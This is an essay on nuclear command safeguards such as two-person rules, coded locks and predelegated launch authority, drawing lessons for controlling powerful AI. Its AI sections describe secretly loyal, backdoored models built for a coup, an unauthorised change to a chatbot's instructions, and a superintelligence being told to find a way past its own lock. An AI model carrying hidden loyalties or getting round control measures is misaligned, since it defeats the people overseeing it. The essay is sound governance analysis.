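In this illustration, a single voter launches wrongly with probability p = 0.001 and fails to act on a valid order with probability q = 0.1. These values are not estimates of how real crews behave. Under a 2-of-2 rule, a wrongful launch requires both voters to err, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. But both must also act on a valid order, so the chance of failing to carry it out rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19.

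With five voters there are ten possible pairs, so the chance that at least two vote wrongly is about 10 × 0.000001, or 0.00001. A valid order fails only if at least four of the five voters fail to act. The probability is 0.00045 for exactly four and 0.00001 for all five, or roughly 0.0005 in total. Compared with a single voter, the 2-of-5 rule is about 100 times less likely to produce a wrongful launch, mainly because it requires a second vote, and about 200 times less likely to fail when the order is valid, because it has three spare crews.

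The last column of the table adds a shared cause, something that misleads every voter at once, with a probability of 0.0001.

| Votes needed | Wrongful launch, independent errors | Failure to act on a valid order | Wrongful launch with a shared cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1-of-1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.000001 | 0.19 | 0.000101 |
| 1-of-5 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.0051 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.00011 |
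| 3-of-5 | 0.00000001 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

The shared cause is ten times rarer than a single voter's error, yet it accounts for about 99% of wrongful launches under the 2-of-2 rule and about 91% under the 2-of-5 rule. Requiring three of the five votes instead of two would make wrongful launches from independent errors a thousand times rarer, but would reduce the total risk by only about 9%. No voting threshold can bring the risk below 0.0001, because the shared cause misleads all the voters at once.

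A false launch order with correct codes would be such a cause. According to Blair, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold all the codes in a launch order, so someone who sent a properly coded message from one of them could mislead every crew. Submarines have a partial defence because, Blair reports, they would surface to confirm an order that arrived without an earlier rise in alert.

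In this calculation, a crew that refused a reckless but valid order would count as a failure to act.

### When several checks fail together

Two Air Force scandals suggest that checks in the nuclear force have been less independent than they looked. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, carrying nuclear warheads without authorisation. It was supposed to be moving cruise missiles without live warheads. Four different groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. An officer in the bomber's crew made the last check but inspected only the pylon with the harmless missiles, not the one with the nuclear warheads.

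The aircraft then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload it and found the mistake. More than 27 hours had passed since crews at Minot finished loading the bomber, according to the U.S. Air Force timeline. The Air Force counted five key breakdowns in procedure.

If each of the four groups had independently missed one live load in a hundred, all four would have missed the same load only once in 100 million times. One incident cannot establish the true rate, but four sound and independent checks are unlikely to have failed on the same day by chance. The unit had probably become careless about the checks in general. The Defense Science Board (2007), which advises the Pentagon, looked for systemic causes rather than one culprit and made 16 recommendations.

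The second scandal involved the launch crews. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a nuclear proficiency test. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Investigators eventually found that 79 officers had behaved unacceptably. Of these, 71 had sent or received answers or other test information, three had asked for it without success, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*.

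If the Air Force had paired its Malmstrom officers at random, both members of about one crew in six would have come from this group. Both might have had gaps in their knowledge that the test should have exposed, and neither had reported the other. The problem may have begun before they reached the base. The Observer-Reporter wrote that instructors at Vandenberg, where all missile crews trained, had "conditioned" students to "expect help on tests". The two-person rule relies on colleagues to recognise and report each other's violations, and many officers at Malmstrom kept quiet about the cheating. Nothing in the affair suggests, however, that any of them would have helped a colleague launch a missile without authorisation.

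The political scientist Scott Sagan had already argued that adding people can make a nuclear site less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), he questioned the rush to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He identified three ways this could backfire. A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats the whole system, such as a guard who secretly works for the attackers and helps them past the others. Social shirking occurs when each guard does less because others are there to do the job. Overcompensation occurs when people feel protected by the extra guards and take more risks.

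The calculation for insider risk is much like the one for launch votes. If one guard in a thousand is a traitor, and a single traitor can carry out an action without approval, the risk is about 1% with ten guards and nearly 10% with a hundred. Requiring more people to approve an action therefore helps less if many others can carry it out without approval.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turns Sagan's argument into a computer simulation of a simplified security force. As the number of guards grew, the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but because it is built from Sagan's assumptions, it cannot show how often the mechanisms occur in real facilities. Minot offers some evidence from a real facility, since social shirking would explain why several groups in a row did not look properly.

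### Signing off changes to an AI model

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to turning a launch key is changing the model. A person who can alter its instructions, retrain it or replace its weights may be able to change how every copy behaves. Developers could require several people to approve each such change. This would work better for these changes than for the model's everyday actions, which would be too numerous to approve one by one.

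The Air Force's requirement that each team member can detect an error would carry over directly, because an executive who signs whatever an engineer submits adds no protection. So would the ban on giving anyone the opportunity to act alone. A developer would need to divide the passwords and permissions as well as the paperwork. Otherwise an engineer could make a change and seek approval afterwards or not at all.

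Developers can also choose a stricter threshold than the missile force, because most changes to a model can wait. A 3-of-5 rule that sometimes delays a good change does little harm, whereas a missile crew that delays may lose its missiles. But pausing a misbehaving system is urgent, so it could need fewer approvals than giving the system new goals or more freedom.

Some developers had adopted parts of this by 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic announced security measures that included requiring two parties to approve access to model weights. The same month, xAI disclosed that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation and got around the company's review process. It promised further checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review. Anthropic's measure mainly protects against theft, and xAI's checks were for a chatbot's instructions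 rather than its training. Neither requires several people to approve every important change to a model.

Of the 2025 proposals, *America's Superintelligence Project* comes closest to the two-person rule, calling for several leaders to sign off on risky training runs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to seize power, recommends audits for secret loyalties (hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group) and security that holds even against a developer's senior executives. It also proposes that governments let no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. These recommendations go further than the American two-person rule because they would also constrain the people at the top. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power.

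The nuclear rule works partly because a launch requires people. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive has replaced the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. No human colleague has to agree, or even knows about it. Requiring two approvals would not help if the second came from an AI system that obeyed the same executive. The approvals would have to come from people whom the executive could not overrule, and the computers would have to reject any change that lacked them.

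Human approvers may not be independent either if they all ask the same AI for advice. Suppose that five people must review a change and any two can approve it. If each judged alone and wrongly approved one harmful change in a thousand, the group would wrongly approve about one in 100,000. Now suppose that they all follow the advice of one AI system, which overlooks one harmful change in a hundred. The group would then wrongly approve about one in a hundred, even if all five had to agree. These numbers are illustrative too, and they may understate the risk because they treat the AI's errors as accidents. If someone had tampered with the AI, it could endorse exactly the changes that person wanted.

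One remedy is to give the approvers different sources of advice, as American warning centres compare radar with infrared satellites. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and approvers could also consult models from different companies. That would help less if the models had learned from similar data and shared blind spots. At least one approver could also examine the code and training data before seeing any AI's opinion. With a superintelligence, however, a proposed change might be too complex for anyone to judge unaided, and the approvers would then be no more independent than the AI systems advising them.

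## Permissive action links, the coded locks on weapons

Guards can protect a nuclear weapon only if they can keep everyone else away from it, and around 1960 American guards in Europe often could not. Truman had kept the bombs out of military hands. In February 1959 Dwight Eisenhower ordered the military to take custody of the remaining weapons deployed at bases and on ships, according to a Pentagon history posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015). Only a reserve in storage stayed with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In Europe, some American bombs were loaded on allied aircraft on alert, and some American warheads were mounted on allied missiles.

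At the end of 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They called American custody of the weapons "fictional", according to a State Department summary held by the National Security Archive. Chet Holifield, who led the tour, told a closed hearing that it was "just a token custody on our part" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with weak governments. He also worried about France, because nobody knew who might come to power after Charles de Gaulle, whose car gunmen had recently hit with seven bullets.

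The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, and in 1958 defence officials had assured Congress that they would keep the nuclear parts away from the aircraft and missiles. When the committee complained, the Pentagon replied that an ally would have to use force and break an international agreement to seize a weapon. This did little to address the risk of a coup, since officers who had overthrown their own government might do both.

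Storing the warheads separately again would have satisfied the law but slowed the response to an attack. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, suggested an American-controlled electronic lock to protect against seizure or what Holifield called "a Colonel's Revolt". The weapons could then stay on the aircraft. The committee recommended permissive action links (PALs) for all weapons in NATO Europe.

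### Kennedy's order of June 1962

John F. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what such a programme would involve. Wiesner's reply of 29 May 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), set out four possible aims, from easiest to hardest. A lock could stop one psychotic individual, or satisfy the legal and political demand for American control. It could prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle. It could also make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign state that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing safeguards partly met the first aim. The last would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet developed.

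Wiesner then gave Kennedy five options for a crash programme.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons assigned to allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
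| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth option in National Security Action Memorandum 160 and ordered urgent research into better locks. The third option would have been enough to protect against allies. Kennedy paid another $13 million to also lock weapons that only Americans handled, which made sense only if American officers might misuse them too. Holifield's committee had not expected this. It wanted locks where foreigners could reach the weapons and thought locks on American ships would cause needless delay.

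The first equipment was crude. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so a combination lock would cover the socket for the plug that armed them. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep the arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner proposed no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon, because it was too small. In March 1963 the government gave the project its highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

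### How a coded lock works

The details of modern PALs are secret, but the principle is public. The lock blocks the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. Some later designs also encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief who cut out the lock would still lack that information.

The early electromechanical locks used four digits, which allow 10,000 combinations. Someone trying one every ten seconds could test them all in about 28 hours. Later locks therefore limit the number of attempts. If a lock allowed ten attempts, a thief guessing at random would have one chance in a thousand against a four-digit code and one in 100 billion against the 12-digit codes of the newest type. After too many wrong entries, the weapon disables itself and has to go back to the factory. Tampering can also disable a weapon. Some weapons wreck their internal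 parts, and others set off their conventional explosives in a way that destroys the weapon without a nuclear explosion.

Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the weapon's code, from a distant headquarters down to the American custodian on the base. If a headquarters holds it, troops can guard, load and fly the weapon without being able to set it off.

An order not to fire works only if the officer with the weapon chooses to obey it. A PAL removes that choice, as long as the officer doesn't have the code. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the codes, so Ukraine could not launch the weapons. In 1994 it agreed to give them up. With enough time, Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the locks or reused the nuclear material. A lock gives its owner time to recover or destroy a weapon, which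 is usually enough against a rebellious officer but may not be against a state.

### Resistance and delay

Military commanders feared that the locks would stop them from carrying out a valid order. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that a rushed device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". An enemy might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, and communications would be poor in a nuclear war. They were already poor in peacetime, and Holifield recalled one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

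Wiesner had already answered part of this objection. If a headquarters could send an order to fire, it could send a number with it, so a lock required no better communications than presidential control did. He added that in an emergency the president could release the numbers to the custodians, which would restore the weapons' earlier readiness. This was a good answer for forces that would wait for an order anyway, but it did not help a unit that was supposed to fire after losing contact, unless the unit already had the number.

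Long-range missiles in the United States got coded locks later. In August 1963 officials put off a decision until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, may have made the locks useless once they were installed. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claims that the command feared the codes would not arrive when needed and set them all to eight zeros. He says that until 1977 crews had to set a panel to that number before turning their keys, and that they all knew it.

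The Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) quoted this denial and stood by his account. Read narrowly, the denial may be compatible with his account, because no crew has ever launched a Minuteman in war, but the Air Force plainly meant to reject the story. Blair served on a missile crew, which makes his account more credible. If he was right, the lock did not restrain the launch officers, though the two-person rule and the need for two crews' votes still did.

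Other forces were also slow to adopt PALs. James Schlesinger, as defence secretary, found in 1974 that some battlefield weapons still had none, and the military took another two years to finish fitting them. American submarines were the last to get a coded control. Their crews now need a key to launch, which is kept in a safe, and the launch order has to include the combination. The Navy had a better case for delay than the Army, since nobody was likely to storm a submerged submarine and it was harder to reach by radio. British submarines still have no such lock.

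Nobody knows whether the locks would have blocked a valid order, as the generals feared, because no president has ordered a nuclear strike since Truman.

### What a lock cannot stop

A PAL stops people who don't have the code from using a weapon. An American launch order contains the codes that unlock the weapons, so even a stronger lock would not block a reckless order from the president. Blair argued in 2018 that restraining a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause would take major changes to the launch procedure.

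The protection also weakens once the president has authorised any use. War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before that moment, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. If one code opened many weapons, a unit with permission to fire one could fire the rest. Wiesner mentioned that different weapons could have different codes, which would let a president release a few at a time, but this makes more work for headquarters during a war.

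### Proposals for a lock on AI

In a 2024 study that mentions "permissive action links for AI", Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. The United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. In the early 1990s it turned down a Chinese request because answering might have revealed too much about American weapon design.

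RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same history to AI. It accepts that a country can make itself safer by making its rivals safer, but warns that technical help could also advance China's AI. It suggests that sharing risk management protocols or incident reports may be safer. A government offered a foreign lock for its most powerful AI would also worry about a hidden switch that would let the supplier disable the system, as Pakistan did about American locks for its nuclear weapons.

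Ding and RAND focus on whether rivals would share a lock, so they don't specify what it would be attached to. Two promising places are the chips that run the model and the file that contains its weights. The training that makes a model refuse certain requests could not serve as the lock, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it.

Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, see chips as a better point of control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain. A chip could require a recent permission, signed with the keyholders' codes, before running a large job. When the permission expired, the chip would stop until the keyholders renewed it.

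A developer could encrypt a model's weights, which would make a stolen file useless without the key. The developer could split the key among several parties by secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer draws a straight line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: height 10 at x = 1, height 13 at x = 2 and height 16 at x = 3. Any two points determine the line, and following it back to x = 0 gives 7. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could have any height at x = 0. To require three people, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share leaves every possible key equally likely.

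Secret sharing improves on the way American custodians divided early PAL codes. If each of two custodians knew half of a four-digit code, either could find the rest in at most 100 guesses. It also eases Lemnitzer's worry about a destroyed headquarters, since a key that any three of five holders can reconstruct survives the loss of any two.

By late 2026 most of the components for such a lock existed. Some AI processors can keep a model's weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, and can prove to a remote computer which software is running. But no leading developer had publicly put its best model behind keys that outsiders held. The company that runs a model normally controls its keys too, like an air base that keeps the PAL codes in its own safe.

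### Copies, and a machine that has to run

A PAL works well because nobody can copy a warhead and because a locked warhead does nothing. Chips meet both conditions fairly well, since nobody can duplicate an advanced chip without a factory and a locked chip cannot run. But the danger comes from the model, which could move to any sufficiently powerful chips without locks, including older ones and those made by countries that had not joined the scheme. Hatz also reports that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium.

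Model weights fail the first condition. Suppose a developer keeps a model at 100 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of letting an unencrypted copy escape. The chance that at least one copy escapes is about 63%. Thieves trying to open 100 warheads at the same odds would have the same chance of opening at least one, but opening one would leave the other 99 locked. A thief with one unencrypted copy of the weights has the whole model and can make more copies. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Once a developer has published them, adding a lock can't secure the copies other people already have.

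Running the model also requires decrypting its weights. If the keyholders assemble the key on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can save the key or the decrypted weights and run the model without the keyholders from then on. To prevent this, the keyholders would have to assemble the key inside protected chips that erase it afterwards. Even then, the developer could have kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from training. Outside keyholders would therefore need to control the machines from the start of training, which is much more intrusive than adding a lock to a finished model.

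The second condition is harder to meet with AI, because a superintelligence must be unlocked to do research, run defences or earn money, whereas a locked warhead still deters an enemy who knows that its owner can unlock it. The owner of a superintelligence would therefore want it unlocked nearly all the time, and anyone able to give it instructions during those hours would not need the code. Like the two-person rule, a lock would work better for controlling changes to the model than for controlling its daily use.

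Even a partial lock would have an unusual weakness. If the superintelligence were obedient and already running for ordinary work, its commander could tell it to find a way past the lock on everything else. The keys and the chips that check them would have to resist an attacker better at finding security flaws than their designers were.

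## Predelegation of launch authority to commanders

If only the president can order a launch, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the president off from the forces. Strategists call this decapitation, and coded locks cannot prevent it. A state that threatens to retaliate in all circumstances therefore needs someone else who can act. Predelegation specifies in advance which officers may order a launch and under what conditions. Russia's Perimetr system and the letters that British prime ministers write for their submarine captains address the same problem in other ways.

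American presidents began to predelegate launch authority in the 1950s. At the time, according to Knight-Boyle, the country had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces. In February 1956 Dwight Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. The following month he adopted a policy that allowed nuclear use to be authorised in advance.

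### Air defence in 1956

The first advance permission covered weapons for shooting down bombers. A panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed it in February 1955. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) gives the reasoning: bombers flew too high and fast for accurate fire, a nuclear blast would make up for a near miss, and there would be little time to ask permission once radar had found them. The panel expected little harm to people on the ground, and estimated that all the air defence weapons together would have about the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

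On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear air-defence weapons over American territory and its coastal approaches. The authorisation was supposed to stay secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, told a magazine in September 1957 that he could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". The remark drew little attention until the *New York Times* reported it a year later.

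By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons, but did not realise how heavily existing plans relied on nuclear ones.

### The instructions of 1959

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation. It also covered responses to attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until he had approved detailed instructions, which took more than two years to draft.

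Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 draft of the authorization. It allowed a commander to use nuclear weapons if the president was unreachable or the commander judged that there was no time to ask. It ruled out using them against minor attacks, limited their number and size to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

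Defining an attack proved difficult. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, checked a later draft in 1958 and recorded his doubts in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its major forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet Union or its allies. Lay asked whether it might come from a country in the Middle East. He also noted that commanders could strike attacking forces inside Soviet bloc territory, so with long-range weapons "defence" could amount to retaliation.

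Eisenhower took a close interest in the wording of the predelegation instructions. In June 1958 he remarked that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted them to certify that they had shown the text to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would find out anyway and try to restrict or expel American forces.

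In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and Strategic Air Command. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains part of the instructions to Strategic Air Command. They allowed the commander to use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity", when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, officers had to confirm the attack through approved procedures, and they could retaliate only against the enemy responsible. The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

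A summary written for Lyndon Johnson in 1964, which the National Security Archive obtained, shows how the conditions on commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons varied with the danger. Senior commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets on the high seas or high in the atmosphere, such as incoming bombers. Otherwise, they had to make every effort to consult him, short of endangering their own command. If Soviet forces attacked Americans overseas and the president was out of reach, commanders could use nuclear weapons against those forces, but could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

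These limits still allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on American forces overseas. Burr points out that if Soviet and allied troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. No coded locks would have prevented this in 1959, and the military had just taken custody of most of the weapons. The instructions therefore gave authority to officers who were already physically able to use them.

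### Commanders who passed the authority down

The 1957 authorisation allowed launch authority to be delegated as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower wanted tighter control, and in December 1958 he insisted that his specific approval be required before authority passed to a commander such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe.

Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, found a looser arrangement in the Pacific when he visited command posts there in 1959 and 1960. He was working on a study for Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the region. According to Ellsberg's *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), Felt had passed his launch authority to subordinates, who could use it if they lost contact with him. The links between Washington and Hawaii and between Hawaii and the western Pacific each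 failed about once a day on average.

Ellsberg also described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* quotes Ellsberg telling reporters in 1977 that the major "felt he could order these planes into action". Berkeleyside's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), a review of Ellsberg's memoir, adds that an American base commander in Korea could have started a nuclear war by mistaking a weather-related radio failure for a Soviet attack.

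The declassified documents support only part of this account. The 1957 authorisation allowed Felt to pass authority to the Seventh Fleet if Eisenhower agreed, but a major with a dozen planes was far below the permitted level. The major may simply have misunderstood his orders, though an officer who wrongly believes he has authority can start a war as easily as one who has it.

### Bundy's warning

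Kennedy knew about the instructions before he took office. Burr (2025) recounts that Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy a booklet with information about them. In January 1961 Ellsberg told the new national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, what he had learned in the Pacific. On 30 January Bundy warned Kennedy that an officer who met a major Russian attack and could not contact the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

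Kennedy left the instructions in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962. His June 1962 order to put locks on weapons in Europe was aimed at people without authority to use them, so it did not address Bundy's worry about officers who had that authority.

Defence secretary Robert McNamara came to share the worry. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond. Fourteen months later he nevertheless recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

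### Furtherance

By then the orders had a code name, Furtherance. The main account is Burr (2012), *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Johnson in March 1964, his military aide noted that if commanders could not reach the president, power would pass to the vice president and then to McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House, not McNamara, came next. The notes are brief, but the people closest to the plan seem to have had the line of succession wrong.

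The orders were also far more destructive than the 1959 text suggests. They called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Burr suspects that the 1964 version lacked an explicit instruction to spare China. The main war plan had allowed the president to withhold strikes on particular countries since about 1963, but a commander acting for a missing president needed separate guidance to do so. Ellsberg dates the split between China and the Soviet Union to around 1959, so the orders continued to treat them as one enemy for about nine years after it.

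Defence secretary Clark Clifford proposed three changes to commanders' orders on 14 October 1968. Commanders would be allowed to strike only the country responsible for an attack, they could make a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the changes essential and said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and President Johnson approved them the next day.

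The third change closed the gap that had let a general use nuclear weapons first. But Johnson kept predelegation, and the new instructions specified how a senior commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if that commander was unavailable.

### When delegation pays

The case for delegation and Bundy's objection to it can be put into one rule. Delegation pays if

A × C × N > M × U

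where A is the yearly chance of an attack, C is the share of attacks that would cut off the commander, and N is the loss from not answering one. M is the yearly chance that any delegate uses the weapons by mistake, and U is the loss from that mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1% a year and that half of all attacks would cut off the president. The chance of needing a delegate is then 0.5% a year. If ten officers have authority and each has an independent 0.01% chance a year of using it by mistake, the total chance of mistaken use is about 0.1% a year. The need for a delegate is five times as likely as a mistake, so delegation is worthwhile only if mistaken use is less than five times as bad as failing to answer an attack.

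Air defence easily meets that condition. Failing to respond to an attack could mean losing a city, while firing by mistake might mean a fairly small explosion high in the air. Eisenhower thought that using these weapons far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter".

Retaliation against the Soviet Union is different. A mistaken strike could start an unintended nuclear war. If the United States failed to retaliate after an attack, that would not add to the deaths from that attack, though it might leave the enemy free to launch another. A mistaken strike could easily be more than five times as bad as a failure to retaliate.

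The case weakens quickly if officers can delegate their authority further. In the table's scenario, each of the ten officers keeps the authority and also passes it to ten subordinates, who may then do the same.

| Officers with authority | Yearly chance of mistaken use | Delegation pays only if mistaken use is less than |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5 times as bad as failing to answer |
| 110 | 1.1% | 0.46 times as bad |
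| 1,110 | 10.5% | 0.05 times as bad |

The extra delegates would be of some use if the attack might also leave the first ten unable to respond. Suppose this happened in one out of five attacks that cut off the president. The chance of needing the 100 subordinates would then be 0.1% a year, but giving them authority would add about one percentage point to the annual risk of mistaken use. Delegating to them would be worthwhile only if a mistaken use were less than a tenth as bad as failing to answer an attack.

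The assumed error rate of 0.01% may also be too low for officers who can act when a link fails. An officer who loses contact once a day faces 365 outages a year. To keep the yearly risk at 0.01%, the officer could mistake no more than about one outage in 3.65 million for an attack. The risk would be higher during a crisis, because officers are then more likely to expect an attack.

The rule leaves out deterrence. If an enemy knows that killing the president will not prevent retaliation, it has less reason to try, so delegation may lower the chance of an attack. But the enemy has to know about the delegation. According to a review by the Independent Institute, Ellsberg argues that keeping it secret defeats this purpose, a problem he calls the "Strangelove Paradox". Soviet planners may have guessed that American commanders had this authority, and Partridge had publicly revealed the air defence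 part. Still, the United States accepted the full risk of mistaken use in return for whatever deterrence came from guesswork.

### Taking the authority back

Delegation becomes less attractive as communications improve. If only one attack in 20 would cut off the president, instead of one in two, the chance of needing a delegate would be 0.05% a year. With ten delegates, delegation would be worthwhile only if mistaken use were less than half as bad as failing to answer an attack.

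Presidents withdrew the authority as warning and communications improved. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado seems to have held the last formal permission. According to Lewis and Tertrais, its commander had to try repeatedly to reach civilian leaders and could use only low-yield defensive weapons over or near the two countries. The permission ended in 1992, although the United States had retired its last nuclear air defence weapons in 1986.

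The timing of the wider withdrawal is less certain. Lewis and Tertrais date the delegation under Furtherance to 1957–1968. The National Security Archive cites work by Bruce Blair indicating that predelegation in some form continued until at least the late 1980s. Knight-Boyle concludes that presidents eventually abolished it, while Burr wrote in 2012 that its status was then not on the public record.

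Secrecy made all of this hard for outsiders to follow. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Scholars began to mention the instructions in the early 1980s, but the government released the main documents only between 1998 and 2012. Even the official history of the October 1968 meeting, the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), printed Rostow's remark about the danger but left out the three changes he meant.

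For decades, a citizen or member of Congress asking who could start a nuclear war would have received the wrong answer. The same could happen with a superintelligence if its developer published a list of the people entitled to command it but kept its emergency instructions secret. An outside inspector would need to see both the list and the instructions.

### Emergency instructions for an AI system

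The counterpart of predelegation would be a standing instruction that lets an AI system take certain actions when it cannot reach its commander. Suppose a superintelligence protects a country's power grid and a cyberattack cuts it off from the officials in charge. The damage might spread if it had to wait for orders. But an instruction that let it do whatever it thought necessary might give it control of the grid after any loss of contact, even one caused by a broken cable.

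The nuclear instructions suggest how to define the trigger for the system's emergency powers. Loss of contact alone should not activate them, because links fail for innocent reasons and because someone who wanted the system to use these powers could cut the link on purpose. The system should first have to confirm the emergency from a source that does not depend on the failed link, as Strategic Air Command had to authenticate an attack. It should also have to try to reach the commander and then a list of successors, in an order agreed on beforehand.

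The scope should be narrow enough that acting on a false alarm would do little harm. The grid's defender might be allowed to isolate infected machines and start backup generators, but not to attack the computers of a suspected enemy. This follows the distinction between shooting down a bomber and striking the country it came from. Furtherance shows the danger of applying a response written for the worst case to every case.

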